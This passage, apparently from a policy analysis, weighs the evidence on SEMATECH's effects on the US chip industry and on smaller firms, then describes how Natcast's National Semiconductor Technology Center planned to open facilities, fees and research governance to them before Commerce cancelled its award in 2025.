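In another of the three studies, Link, Teece and Finan did not use research budgets. As Flamm and Wang describe it, they took a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993, asked the member companies what the results were worth, and calculated a rate of return on what the members had put in. The members had never kept systematic records of the benefits. Some were willing to guess, and the study counted the benefit to the others as zero, so Link, Teece and Finan thought they had probably underestimated the return. But the return could also have been overestimated, because companies that like a programme may guess generously and a sample of completed projects could leave out the failures. In *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, Link and Finan (1997) attribute the lack of such studies to a belief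 among members and consortium managers that the work would be cumbersome and lack rigour.

Irwin and Klenow cite a trade-press report that Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, in return for about $17 million a year. This is Intel's own estimate, with no comparison group. Even a perfect measure of members' returns would leave out the effects on everyone else, including taxpayers.

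The third study, Horrigan's 1996 doctoral dissertation, measured how share prices responded when SEMATECH announced a technical result. According to Flamm and Wang, shares in members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM, AT&T and Hewlett-Packard, rose strongly. Shares in companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and Texas Instruments, hardly moved. There was also some evidence that non-members gained.

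Competition may have forced chip sellers to pass on their savings, so that much of the benefit went to chip buyers. Irwin and Klenow's sample omits the companies that gained most on the stock market, and if non-members also gained, comparing them with members understates what SEMATECH achieved. However, share prices only reflect what investors expected, which may have been wrong.

The members' decision to keep paying after the subsidy ended is stronger evidence that SEMATECH helped. Flamm and Wang write that the only certain thing about SEMATECH is that a substantial portion of its members found it worth having. Not all of them did, since three of the original 14 had left by early 1993. A company will also pay for research that helps it against its competitors, whether or not the public gains.

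### GAO's verdict in 1992

In September 1992, after five years of federal funding, GAO concluded that SEMATECH had shown that a consortium of this kind can help improve an industry's technological position while protecting public money. It credited the companies' leadership of the programme and the close involvement of their senior executives. But it was unsure whether anyone could repeat the result elsewhere, or what conditions that would require.

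According to GAO, SEMATECH's achievement fell short of its original goal of regaining world leadership in manufacturing for the United States by the end of 1992. GAO expected American firms to match Japan in equipment by then, but it expected Japanese plants to still have lower costs because a larger share of their chips worked.

GAO considered equipment suppliers the main beneficiaries. Of the 26 supplier executives it interviewed, 23 said that their relations with SEMATECH's members had improved since the members adopted guidelines for working with suppliers. GAO also spoke to ten chip makers outside the consortium. Most had benefited only slightly, but five thought SEMATECH was improving the industry's competitive position at least moderately. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994) similarly found in *SEMATECH and collaborative research* that the first aim, developing the next generation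 of manufacturing technology, had been hard to achieve, but that the more modest work on common technology and with equipment makers had brought significant tangible results.

The effect on American jobs was less clear. Several members were building advanced plants in Europe and Asia, and others had joined foreign competitors to develop new chips, as IBM had with Toshiba and Siemens. GAO thought the equipment industry might employ more people because of SEMATECH, but it found the effect on jobs in the much larger chip industry hard to assess.

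GAO relied mostly on interviews and technical milestones. These are good evidence of what SEMATECH did and what the people involved thought of it, but they can't show how the industry would have fared without SEMATECH.

### Other explanations for the recovery

Irwin and Klenow list three changes that happened around the same time as SEMATECH and may explain most of the industry's improvement. The dollar had fallen sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad and Japanese chips more expensive in the United States. A trade agreement with Japan had reduced foreign competition. And demand was shifting from memory chips, where Japanese firms were strongest, to microprocessors.

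The timing supports these explanations for the early part of the recovery. American chip makers' profits began to improve in 1988, the year before SEMATECH finished the first chips it made entirely in its own fab. Manufacturing research takes at least a year or so to affect a company's results, whereas a cheaper dollar can affect the next order. By 1992, American profits had been recovering for four years, but Japanese plants still had better yields.

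The move to microprocessors also began before SEMATECH. Intel stopped making the main type of memory chip in the mid-1980s, after Japanese competitors had driven it and others out of that market. The shift continued for years, with microprocessors growing from 29% of American chip shipments in 1995 to more than 46% in 2004, according to Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*. A country's share of world chip sales can rise because it specialises in the fastest-growing product, even if its factories get no better.

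The case that SEMATECH helped the equipment makers is stronger. It directed much of its money to them after 1989, and Moore pointed out that American suppliers began to regain market share at about the time the consortium was getting started. Members' executives also said that they had started buying more American machines because of it. The weaker dollar would have helped suppliers too, so SEMATECH can't be credited with all of their gains, but there is a clear link between its work and those gains.

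Moore made a bolder argument for the public investment, saying that the government had put about $850 million into SEMATECH and that Intel alone now paid more than that in taxes every quarter. His argument assumes that Intel would have earned much less without SEMATECH, but that is disputed, and most of Intel's success came from microprocessors.

Flamm's later work suggests that SEMATECH's biggest effect may have come after the recovery had begun. In 1992 SEMATECH set out to shorten the time between generations of manufacturing technology from three years to two, using the industry's roadmaps to coordinate the change. The two-year cycle took hold around 1995. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 40% a year in the first half of the 1990s and by 62% a year in the second half.

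Flamm estimates that cheaper manufacturing accounted for about half of this decline, and that the faster cycle accounted for between a sixth and a third of that half. That puts the faster cycle's share of the whole decline between a twelfth and a sixth. Even a twelfth would have saved computer buyers a lot of money, because microprocessor prices were falling so fast. Flamm thinks the estimate is too low, since smaller circuits are also faster.

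Flamm acknowledges that competition was intensifying worldwide, so SEMATECH may not deserve credit for all of the faster cycle. He was also not a neutral observer, because he had helped devise the government's policy of encouraging SEMATECH to admit foreign companies. But if he is even roughly right, most of the benefit went to customers and to chip makers around the world, and a comparison of American members with American non-members would not have measured it.

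### Did new firms enter?

Irwin and Klenow describe their work as a small step towards estimating SEMATECH's return to society. Nobody has produced a full estimate, which would have to include gains and losses to customers and to companies outside the consortium. It would also have to account for companies whose creation SEMATECH caused or prevented.

In theory, SEMATECH could have either helped or hurt new firms. Flamm and Wang argue that if sharing lowered the members' costs, chip making became more profitable, which should have attracted newcomers to the industry and to SEMATECH. The newcomers' research would then have made up for some of what the members had cut. But if newcomers don't get the same savings, a consortium that lowers its members' costs gives established firms an advantage and raises the barrier to entry. Moore's observation that essentially no new American companies joined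 is a reason to doubt the more hopeful account, although better machines would have helped any newcomer that could afford a fab.

Irwin and Klenow, and Flamm and Wang, used company data that are poorly suited to settling this question. The data cover only firms established enough to appear in Compustat, so start-ups that failed early or never raised the money to begin are missing. Both pairs of researchers controlled for company age, but only to keep it from distorting their estimates of research spending.

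Of the 46 companies that Flamm and Wang added to the sample, 19 were fabless and only three were manufacturers with a broad range of chips. This fits an industry in which most newcomers avoided the cost of a fab, which would help explain why they didn't join SEMATECH. But some of the 46 were old firms, so this isn't a count of newcomers. A proper test would count the firms with their own fabs that started up before and after 1987, and compare the change with the trends in fabless firms and in other countries.

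## Did SEMATECH serve small firms or the large ones that ran it?

SEMATECH began with only 14 members in an industry of hundreds of firms. Its loudest critic was T.J. Rodgers, who ran Cypress Semiconductor, a memory chip maker founded in 1982. In *High-Tech Hoax*, an article adapted from his testimony to Congress, Rodgers (1993) called the members giants and credited new companies like his own with much of the industry's recovery.

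SEMATECH's rules plainly favoured large, established manufacturers. It is less clear that they did small firms much harm, and many new chip companies had little use for SEMATECH because they paid other firms to make their chips. Company accounts can't show whether SEMATECH helped or hurt the firms outside it, so the evidence has to come from its rules, its contracts and what those firms did instead of joining.

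### What membership cost a small firm

Each member owed 1% of its annual chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Firms with sales below $100 million therefore owed more than 1%, while those with sales above $1.5 billion owed less.

| Annual chip sales | 1% of sales | Dues owed | Dues as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $1 million | 2% |
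| $200 million | $2 million | $2 million | 1% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $15 million | 0.3% |

The smallest firm in the table pays nearly seven times the rate of the largest.

Webre explained in 1987 that the planners capped contributions to stop any one company from dominating the consortium by paying for too much of it. The cap also let the largest members pay a smaller percentage of their sales. The minimum contribution is harder to defend. Irwin and Klenow point out that a consortium formed to share research has to require some contribution, or firms will pay very little and use what the others paid for. But a flat 1% of sales would have done that without charging small firms a higher rate.

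Rodgers (2025), in *Semiconductor Subsidies?*, a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, says that SEMATECH's board set the dues so high that Cypress couldn't afford to join. His own figures make this hard to believe, at least for 1990. In an interview that year, Postrel and Postrel's *The New Mr. Chips*, he described Cypress as a $200 million company that made a 23% profit and spent 26% of its sales on research. Its dues would have been $2 million, out of profits of about $46 million. They would have been more of a burden in 1987, when Cypress was smaller.

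Lending engineers was probably a bigger obstacle. According to Irwin and Klenow, executives at Cypress and other small firms said they couldn't send their best people to Austin for a year or more. In 1993 Cypress had just over 70 technologists, and Rodgers estimated that $1 million would employ ten with doctorates. The fewest engineers any member had at SEMATECH in September 1989 was three. If Cypress had lent that many, it would have been paying about $300,000 a year for about 4% of its technologists to work there.

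Rodgers told the Postrels that members could subtract the salaries of lent engineers from their dues. If he was right, the salaries cost members nothing extra, but a small firm would still have had to do without the engineers. He also said that companies used the scheme to get rid of their worst staff during a slump. But one member told GAO that it screened seven applicants for each one it put forward.

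Most small firms probably stayed out of SEMATECH because its research was worth less to them, rather than because of the dues. By the rough calculation from Irwin and Klenow's results, a dollar of the research was worth about nine cents to a member. At that rate, a $200 million programme would have been worth $18 million a year to Cypress, nine times its dues. Irwin and Klenow noticed the same problem with their model, since all but the smallest firms should have tried to join if the research had been equally useful to everyone, and most didn't. One likely reason it was worth less to small firms is that a method for spoiling fewer wafers saves more money for a company that makes more wafers.

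Small firms also doubted that they could influence the research. Formally, they would have had an equal say, because each member had one vote on the board regardless of how much it paid. Irwin and Klenow report only that larger firms were reputed to have more influence over spending. That is plausible, since a company with 27 engineers in Austin will hear about and shape a project before a company with three.

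### Machines that outsiders couldn't buy

The best evidence for Rodgers's side is that SEMATECH originally required suppliers to sell any machine they developed with its help only to members for the first year.

Reason's 1992 article *DRAM Scam* gives Rodgers's account of how he discovered this. Its author, Brink Lindsey, was a lawyer who represented foreign clients in trade matters. In 1989, Cypress engineers visited Westech, a company that made machines for polishing wafers, and weren't allowed to see one machine in a back room. Westech's managers wouldn't explain why. The next year Rodgers became an expert witness in a court case over whether SEMATECH owed local taxes, which let him read its contracts. One of them required Westech to withhold its new equipment from non-members for a year after its normal release date. He said he saw two similar contracts, one also with Westech and one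 with Applied Materials, a leading supplier.

By 2025 Rodgers remembered the machine as a silicon etcher at a trade show, so the details of the story are uncertain. But SEMATECH admitted that the contracts existed, and a spokesman told *Reason* that members should have the first chance to use the technology because they were paying $100 million for it.

This defence ignores the suppliers and taxpayers who also paid. Webre (1990), in *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation*, reports that SEMATECH paid no more than a quarter to a third of the cost of developing a new machine, and the supplier paid the rest. About half of SEMATECH's money came from the government, so its members received a year's exclusive access to the machine in return for about an eighth to a sixth of the cost. Taxpayers, including the excluded chip companies, contributed about the same amount.

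The restriction, like the members' early rights to SEMATECH's intellectual property, rewarded companies for paying dues but slowed spillovers. Irwin and Klenow argue that if SEMATECH existed to commit firms to research with large spillovers, it could hardly have kept its members without both the subsidy and some exclusive benefit.

A generation of manufacturing technology then lasted about three years, so a delay of up to a year took up to a third of it from non-members. Being late can also raise a firm's costs, because chip makers learn by producing. Reason gives a common rule of thumb that production costs fall by about 30% each time a manufacturer's total output doubles. By that rule, a member that used its head start to make four times as many chips as a newcomer (two doublings) would have about half the newcomer's cost per chip.

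In practice the handicap was probably smaller than that. The restriction applied only to machines that SEMATECH had helped develop. Webre's June 1990 list has 21 joint development projects, and some of those were for materials, test chips or university research. A non-member could still buy other American machines, or Japanese ones. The technology writer George Gilder also told Reason that getting a new machine first was a mixed blessing, because it often didn't work properly yet and the first customers had to help fix it.

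Cypress did well without early access. It was growing fast and had a 23% profit margin, which makes it a poor example of the harm done by exclusion. Rodgers told Postrel and Postrel that he worried about other small, energetic companies catching up, not SEMATECH's members. Weaker firms may have suffered more, but they left no comparable testimony.

SEMATECH suspended the restriction in late 1991, a few months after Rodgers had described it to Congress. By then equipment makers were also complaining, because it kept them from selling to non-members for a year. Members kept a right of first refusal, which in effect let them buy new machines six to nine months before non-members could. That lead was still a sixth to a quarter of a three-year generation.

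SEMATECH also gave members free use of new machines, which it bought and installed in their plants for its equipment improvement projects. The member tested the machine, reported the results and could later buy it at a discount. Reason describes a case in which Intel received an etching machine worth $1.5 million, $700,000 towards installing it and $1.2 million for evaluating it. The total of $3.4 million equaled 23% of Intel's annual dues. The largest project put 14 machines for printing circuits, worth about $2 million each, in the plants of four members.

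Members gave something in return. Testing a machine takes up engineers' time and space on a production line, and GCA, which made the printing machines, badly needed feedback from large customers. But SEMATECH was spending partly public money on equipment that its members might have bought anyway, and a small manufacturer outside the consortium could not volunteer as a tester. Webre thought that spending the money on developing new machines would normally serve the public better. SEMATECH's officers told him they were unlikely to repeat the arrangement with another supplier.

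### Foreign owners and departing members

SEMATECH also barred foreign-owned firms from joining, even if they made their chips in the United States. *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer, 1989), a report for the consortium's federal advisory council, describes the rule as a way to stop foreign competitors from getting the technology too quickly.

But the members were free to work with those competitors. *A Report to Congress*, by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, lists several partnerships from 1989. Texas Instruments and Hitachi began selling each other's memory products, Motorola extended its exchange of technology with Toshiba, and Intel agreed to market memory chips made by a small Japanese firm. A large American company could draw on both SEMATECH and a Japanese partner, while the partner couldn't join SEMATECH. This privilege came with American ownership,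 though, and the rule against foreign members did small American firms little harm and, if anything, spared them some competition.

Departures from SEMATECH are a better test of whether it neglected its smaller members. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. Rodgers called LSI Logic and Micron the two most entrepreneurial members and treated their departure as evidence that the consortium had failed.

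According to Irwin and Klenow, all three companies complained about SEMATECH's change of direction. They had joined to develop processes for making more advanced chips, and they thought SEMATECH was now handing out cash to equipment companies instead.

The change may have suited some members better than others. Webre notes that IBM was making chips with features 0.8 microns wide while another member, Rockwell, was at 1.8 microns. IBM had its own advanced process and could use a better machine right away. A member that had hoped to get an advanced process from SEMATECH would have been more disappointed. But size doesn't fully explain the discontent, since AT&T, one of the largest members, also reserved the right to leave in early 1994. None of the three members that left is on record as blaming the dues or the dominance of bigger companies.

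### Did the benefits reach outsiders?

SEMATECH's defenders replied that it shared the equipment with all American companies, whether or not they were members. Irwin and Klenow quote a 1993 paper that makes this claim, co-written by William Spencer, who was then running the consortium. The claim had not been true two years earlier, but by 1993 non-members could get the equipment after a delay of several months.

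Willsie's 2011 blog post *Grounding Our Innovation Policy Debate* goes further and says the government made SEMATECH license its discoveries quickly so that small firms could compete. Willsie offers no evidence, and the original rules gave members two years of exclusive use. GAO's interviews with ten chip makers outside the consortium are a better guide, and most of the ten said they had benefited only slightly.

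There is stronger support for the argument that small equipment makers gained. Mayer estimated that about 500 equipment makers operated in the United States, most with annual sales below $10 million, and 140 suppliers belonged to SEMATECH's sister organisation. Losing bidders for SEMATECH's contracts got a detailed briefing on what chip makers wanted. Webre reports that the industry's published research priorities also helped firms with little capital by letting them postpone work that nobody would need soon.

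Some small suppliers were unhappy with SEMATECH. It judged bidders partly on whether they looked likely to succeed as businesses, and winners had to cover at least two-thirds of the development cost themselves. Some small suppliers told Webre that chip makers had become less willing to fund their research separately because so much money now went through SEMATECH. To help, SEMATECH paired inventive small firms with more experienced ones, which worked for some of them.

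Mayer's report also suggests that a stronger supplier industry would probably have larger firms, with fewer companies entering and leaving. These were reasonable hopes for an industry losing to big Japanese competitors, though they are close to the opposite of making entry easier. There is good evidence that SEMATECH helped American suppliers, but this doesn't mean it made starting a new one easier.

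The evidence is thinner for small chip makers. Horrigan found that non-members' share prices also seemed to rise, which is evidence of spillovers, but this finding covers only companies that were already publicly traded. Flamm and Wang suggest that higher profits would attract new firms. Irwin and Klenow cite an opposing argument by the economist L. Cohen that a consortium covering only part of an industry harms the firms left outside. Nobody has tested either argument on SEMATECH.

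### How new chip firms got started

While SEMATECH was helping established manufacturers run their fabs, it was becoming possible to start a chip company without owning a fab. A new firm first needed a cheap way to test whether its design worked.

This was expensive because the manufacturer needs a set of masks, the templates that carry the pattern for each layer of the circuit, and then has to run wafers through the whole process. A wafer normally holds hundreds of copies of the same chip. A designer testing an idea may need only a dozen, but has to pay for all the masks and the full run.

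MOSIS, a service at the University of Southern California, let designers share the cost of making chips by putting many people's designs on one wafer. It began in 1981 with money from DARPA, which later oversaw SEMATECH. Users sent in their designs as computer files that followed a common set of rules. MOSIS combined the designs on one set of masks, paid a commercial manufacturer to make the wafers, and sent each user the finished chips. If the masks and the run cost a hypothetical $50,000, each of 25 designs sharing the wafers would cost $2,000.

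MOSIS at first served mainly university researchers and government contractors, and later took commercial customers. It suited prototypes and small batches, not mass production. Its contribution to new companies is hard to measure because much of it came through students who learned to design chips by testing real ones. Still, it is a clear case of public money giving small users access to expensive plants. MOSIS bought time in other companies' fabs and divided it among its users, so it didn't need to build its own.

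Private firms sold similar access. In an advertisement in Electronics (1991), Orbit Semiconductor, a California manufacturer, listed 19 dates between April and December on which it would start a prototype run. Customers could pick a date and book a place.

Once a design worked, the firm needed someone to produce it in volume. Some fabless firms used established chip makers that had spare capacity, and others used foundries. TSMC, the best known foundry, started in 1987, the same year as SEMATECH, with substantial backing from Taiwan's government. So firms that did without SEMATECH sometimes still benefited from public money.

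In 1992, Reason magazine named Altera, Cirrus Logic, Cypress, Weitek and Xilinx as young companies with some of the highest returns in the American chip industry. Only Cypress made its own chips. Xilinx, which sold chips that customers could program, had most of them made in Japan. Congress had funded SEMATECH because Japanese plants were better than American ones, but Xilinx was profiting by using those plants.

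Better software also helped by automating much of the design work, so a small team could finish in months what had once taken a large group years. Gilder estimated that new chip designs rose from about 10,000 a year in the mid-1980s to more than 100,000. The software complemented foundries, because designing chips cheaply is of little use to a firm that can't get them made.

Rodgers points out that Nvidia and Broadcom, the two most valuable chip companies in the world when he wrote in 2025, never joined SEMATECH and never manufactured chips. He concludes that the government backed the wrong firms. Their success shows that a chip designer could grow very large without belonging to a manufacturing consortium, but not that SEMATECH held them back. Foundries buy their machines from many of the same suppliers as other chipmakers, so any improvement SEMATECH made to those machines may have reached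 fabless firms through the foundries.

To join SEMATECH, a company with $50 million in sales had to pay at least $1 million a year and lend scarce engineers, in return for knowledge that was mostly useless without a fab. It could instead pay a foundry for one prototype run, see whether the chip worked, and then order as many wafers as it expected to sell.

A foundry also has much more to gain from small firms than SEMATECH's members did. Small customers help fill a foundry's plant and don't compete with it. A small firm's $1 million contribution would hardly have changed SEMATECH's $200 million budget, and the firm might have used what it learned to take members' customers.

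Paying for access also has a weakness, because customers don't get a vote on which technology a foundry develops next. When its plants are full, the foundry can also serve its largest buyers first. A small designer is then in much the same position as Cypress's engineers outside the back room at Westech. MOSIS had less reason to favour large customers, because DARPA was paying it to serve people who needed only a few chips.

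## How was the National Semiconductor Technology Center meant to open costly facilities to smaller firms?

SEMATECH helped companies that owned fabs run them better. The NSTC's planners also wanted to help companies without fabs by giving them access to expensive equipment they didn't own. Natcast's *Strategic Plan FY 2025-2027* (2024) describes shared facilities for members "regardless of size or type of organization". Natcast hoped that making ideas cheaper to test would bring new companies into the industry.

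### What the law requires

Congress first required the centre in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. The CHIPS Act of 2022 amended the requirement, now section 4656(c) of Title 15 of the US Code, and provided $11 billion for the NSTC and three related research programmes.

According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit of the Commerce Department's use of CHIPS Act money, the department must work with the Defense Department to set up the centre as a public-private consortium that includes companies, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. The consortium must do advanced research and build prototypes, with an emphasis on areas such as packaging chips and testing new materials. It must create an investment fund with the private sector to support start-ups and their joint projects with universities and established companies. It must also work with employers,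 colleges and training bodies to draw more people into chip-related courses.

Only the duty to create an investment fund mentions start-ups. None of the duties gives small firms a right to use the machines or limits membership fees. Commerce and Natcast chose to open the facilities widely, but a later operator could restrict access and still fulfil these duties. The 2022 amendments did make shared facilities easier to build. According to the legal website Counsel Stack, they let the department pay for construction and required it to "capitalize" the investment fund, which means putting money into it as well as establishing it.

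### Between the laboratory and the production line

A university laboratory can make a few working transistors from a new material, but a manufacturer needs to know whether ordinary production machines can make billions of them on large wafers. A company could test this on its production line, but it would lose money whenever it stopped the line for somebody else's experiment, and an unfamiliar material might contaminate the equipment.

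Natcast called this the "lab-to-fab gap". Drawing on an April 2023 Commerce strategy paper, it placed the NSTC's work between basic science and commercial production. The centre would concentrate on developing ideas until they had been shown to work, and private investors would pay for more of the later stages.

IFP's *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), based on dozens of interviews with founders and investors, describes how start-ups struggle to move from the laboratory to a commercial fab. They build their first prototypes with precise laboratory tools and usually meet the rougher conditions of a fab around their second large round of funding, when their early money is running out. Design software causes trouble even sooner. Suppliers give young companies generous discounts but charge much more once a company has raised a certain amount, so some start-ups can't afford to raise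 the money. IFP estimates that a chip start-up with 50 employees might spend $10 million in its first year and soon need $30 million or $40 million a year.

Start-ups differ in how much they need a fab. In one count that IFP cites, 750 of 1,343 venture-backed chip start-ups were design firms, which can order their chips from a foundry. The companies that lack a place to test their ideas are mostly those with a new material, machine or manufacturing step, because they have to change the production line to run the test.

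### Three facilities and a shared wafer

Natcast planned a facility for research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in Albany, New York, where SEMATECH had moved. EUV machines print the finest patterns on leading-edge chips. Natcast sought a partner that already had these machines and awarded $825 million to NY Creates, a nonprofit, to run the facility, called the EUV Accelerator. Members from any part of the supply chain could have applied to use it, and visiting researchers and students would have worked alongside the centre's staff. A small firm, for instance, could have tested whether its new light-sensitive coating formed sharp lines at the dimensions leading manufacturers use.

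The second facility, a new plant in Arizona, was for building prototypes. Natcast provisionally chose the Arizona Commerce Authority to run it, in partnership with Arizona State University. The plant would process 300-millimetre wafers, so that a method developed there could move more easily to a commercial fab. It would also have a "baseline flow", a complete and stable recipe for making standard chips. A member could change one step, such as by substituting a new material, and compare the resulting chips with those from the unchanged recipe to tell whether its change or something else on the line had spoiled the wafers.

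Natcast listed process flows, which AT&T had refused to share at SEMATECH, among the assets its members would be able to use. Somebody would still have had to supply them, and the companies with the best process flows had the same reasons as AT&T to keep them private. This might have mattered less in Arizona, though, since a slightly dated process flow is good enough for many comparisons.

The Arizona site would also have packaged chips. Advanced packaging joins several small chips, or chiplets, so closely that they work almost as one. Natcast expected small businesses and universities to use the plant because they couldn't afford such equipment, and large companies to use it for risky ideas they lacked the resources to explore alone.

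The third facility, in California, was for chip design. It would have housed Natcast's offices, members' meetings, and research on design software and hardware security. For a small firm, the most useful part would probably have been an online service, the "design enablement gateway". Members could have used it to rent design software, sample designs that had already been tested, shared data, and machines that imitate a chip so designers can check it before it is manufactured. Each member would have worked in a secure "digital chamber", with specialists available to help. This part of the NSTC most resembles shared secure computing, because rival companies would have kept confidential work on a system run by someone else. The service would have depended on software suppliers agreeing to offer their products through it, and they might not have wanted to undercut their own full prices.

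Natcast also planned to put several members' designs on one wafer, as MOSIS does. This didn't require a new fab, because Natcast would have arranged it with chip makers that had received CHIPS Act subsidies. It wanted access to manufacturing processes that commercial shared runs didn't offer. Its engineers would have helped members check their designs before manufacturing.

A start-up might have used several of these services in turn. In one of Natcast's examples, a member wins a small "seedling" grant to explore an idea, simulates the design through the gateway, and then seeks money from the investment fund to expand.

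### What members paid

Natcast opened membership on 30 September 2024, as Semiconductor Digest (2024) reported. "Core" members were companies, universities and laboratories that worked on chips or designed products that used them. "Affiliate" members, such as investors, trade unions and law firms, paid a flat $2,000 or $5,000 a year for fewer benefits.

Natcast's *Membership Pricing* (2024) set eight levels of core fee for chip companies. At full price, they ran from $5,000 a year for a company with less than $10 million in chip-related revenue to $3 million for one with more than $50 billion. The level depended on the revenue of the company's ultimate parent, so a large company couldn't get the small-firm rate by joining through a small subsidiary. Universities paid $6,000 to $50,000, depending on how much federal research money they spent. Companies that used chips but didn't sell them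 paid at most $450,000. Natcast discounted most fees by about two-thirds for 2025 and planned a one-third discount for 2026.

The table compares the full-price fees with SEMATECH's dues for companies of different sizes.

| Annual chip sales | SEMATECH dues | NSTC base fee (2027) |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $1 million (20%) | $5,000 (0.1%) |
| $50 million | $1 million (2%) | $50,000 (0.1%) |
| $200 million | $2 million (1%) | $150,000 (0.075%) |
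| $1 billion | $10 million (1%) | $500,000 (0.05%) |
| $5 billion | $15 million (0.3%) | $1 million (0.02%) |

The difference is larger in real terms, because inflation has made a dollar worth much less than in SEMATECH's day. Smaller companies still tended to pay a larger share of their sales, as they did at SEMATECH. A firm with sales of $50 million would have paid five times the rate of a firm with $5 billion. The fee also rose from $5,000 to $50,000 when a company's revenue reached $10 million. But a fee of a tenth of a percent of sales is unlikely to keep anyone out. A small firm could also join without sending its engineers, because Natcast offered residencies at its facilities as an optional benefit.

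SEMATECH's dues paid for half of its research, whereas the NSTC's base fee bought events, reports, and the right to apply for grants and join some projects. *Driving Collaboration and Innovation*, Natcast's guide for prospective members, lists the EUV centre, the prototyping plant, the design gateway, the shared wafers and the use of the NSTC's intellectual property as costing extra. The fee schedule doesn't give prices for any of these, so it shows that a small firm could afford to join but not whether it could afford to make a prototype.

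The low fees also could not have supported the centre. If all 200 members had paid the top rate at full price, they would have contributed $600 million a year, less than the award for the Albany facility alone. The actual total would have been far lower, because the members included universities and few chip companies have annual sales near $50 billion.

### Who would choose the research

Before Natcast wrote its plan, two think tanks had published different ideas about who should run the centre. CSIS wanted industry to lead, as it had at SEMATECH, where everyone on the technical advisory boards came from a member company. CSIS thought this was why SEMATECH could abandon a failing plan so quickly. But CSIS warned that the NSTC's much broader task would make agreement harder, and that its managers would have to consider smaller companies and start-ups. As one precedent, it cited SEMATECH's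 work with Sandia, a federal laboratory whose staff helped small equipment makers individually.

IFP wanted the NSTC to be independent enough to take on long-term problems that existing companies had no reason to solve. It feared that the centre would otherwise subsidise research that large firms already planned. Some of those firms had asked for separate centres around the country. Micron wanted one for memory chips beside its plant in Boise, Idaho, and Intel offered to set one up for packaging. Universities, federal laboratories and fabless firms preferred stronger central control.

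IFP proposed building the centre around one main campus and funding it mostly with public money for the first five years, so that no company could demand concessions in return for its contribution. Fees for joint projects would become more important over the next five years. The centre would do little paid work for individual companies until after its first decade. The Belgian centre IMEC had followed a similar path, with public money supplying 90% of its budget in 1984, half in 1992 and a fifth by 2004.

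SEMATECH's history gives some support to both sides. Industry leadership let it change course, but the changes mainly helped equipment suppliers and companies with fabs. IFP's concern seems more serious for a body that is supposed to admit outsiders, because the companies with the most experience to offer have the least need to borrow a machine.

Natcast's arrangements were closer to IFP's. Natcast's independent board of trustees oversaw the NSTC, and its staff would set the research agenda with advice from members. A steering committee of federal agencies had one seat for the private sector. Members could suggest research topics and nominate themselves for advisory boards, but Natcast's *Core Membership* (2024) doesn't list a vote among their benefits. Every SEMATECH member had a vote.

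Natcast compromised on location. Its facilities were in three states instead of on one campus, but it didn't put any of them under a chip company's control.

Large companies still held most of the seats on Natcast's Technical Advisory Board, which advised on research. Of the 19 members Natcast (2025) named that May, 13 came from large companies, including five of SEMATECH's founders (Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments, Micron and AMD). Two came from smaller firms, Deca Technologies and Ayar Labs, and two were professors. The others worked for Natcast and the Commerce Department. Members would serve staggered terms of one to three years, so new people would join, but not necessarily from smaller companies.

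There is little sign that the board had steered Natcast's research, though it could have done so without a vote, since Natcast would have found it awkward to ignore 13 of the industry's largest companies. In October 2024, before the board existed, Natcast proposed to start with energy-efficient AI hardware, cleaner manufacturing and chip security. Six months earlier, IFP had suggested much the same topics as examples of research that companies neglect. The target for AI hardware was a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a decade, a hundred times the gain expected from the industry's trend. When Natcast announced the board, it expected to publish its first full research agenda within months. Commerce voided Natcast's award that August.

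### Who could use the results

IFP also wanted the NSTC to license its discoveries widely. For the first decade, as many members as possible would get royalty-free, non-exclusive licences. After that, the centre could begin to favour the companies that had worked on a particular project. IFP reasoned that a publicly funded consortium can share its results more freely than one funded by members' dues, which has to reserve its results for members or they will resent outsiders who use the research without paying.

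To support this, IFP says that SEMATECH failed because members stopped paying after it stopped giving them two years of exclusive rights. But the members that left early had other complaints, and the consortium kept running on members' dues after its subsidy ended. IFP's general point is still reasonable, because SEMATECH had thought it needed to offer members some exclusive benefits.

Start-ups also worry that they may have to reveal what they already know. Most of a young company's value may lie in one invention, and IFP notes that a leak to an established competitor could prevent it from raising its next round of funding. IFP recommended asking start-ups to contribute less of their existing technology than large firms.

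Natcast said it wanted a diverse range of organisations to have access to new inventions while their owners' interests stayed protected. But basic membership would not have included a royalty-free licence to the NSTC's intellectual property, and members would have had to pay extra to use it. According to Natcast's *Download Our Intellectual Property Policy*, its first set of rules, which it gave only to members, covered early research projects. Rules for work in the shared facilities were to follow.

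The plan let members pay for their own research at the NSTC and keep full ownership of the results. This would have suited a start-up with a secret to protect, which could have used the equipment much as a foundry's customer does. A large company could have done the same and afforded many more hours on the equipment.

### Who would get the machines

Natcast's plan contains no rule for dividing machine time if members wanted more than the facilities could provide. This was probably the biggest gap in its protection against capture by incumbents. Without reserved hours or a limit on any one company's use, large firms could have taken all the available time by booking early and paying the going rate.

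Natcast's measures of success might not have revealed the problem. It planned to track how heavily members used the equipment, but a plant full of one company's wafers would score well. It also planned to count the members that had used a facility at least once, but a start-up that visited once and a large manufacturer that ran a hundred projects would each count as one member.

The price of each use mattered as much as the wait for access. If the Albany centre had hosted 1,000 projects a year for ten years and had to recover its $825 million from users, each project would have cost its user $82,500 before staff, power or materials. Public money could have spared small firms that charge, but only if Natcast had set prices to cover just running costs or had given small firms a discount on use as well as on membership.

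The graduated fees were the only safeguard that had begun to work. Natcast registered 200 companies and academic institutions, compared with SEMATECH's 14 founding members. Those that joined in 2025 got the largest discount, at a time when Natcast could offer mostly events, advice and the chance to apply for grants. The Arizona plant, licences to the NSTC's inventions and the chance for start-ups to pitch to investment funds weren't due to be available until 2026 at the earliest.

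## Why was Natcast's award cancelled, and what followed?

Natcast lost its funding less than a year after it began signing up members. On 25 August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (2025) wrote to its chief executive, Deirdre Hanford, that the Biden administration had created Natcast illegally. He said this made Natcast's agreement with the Commerce Department void, and that the department would not abide by it.

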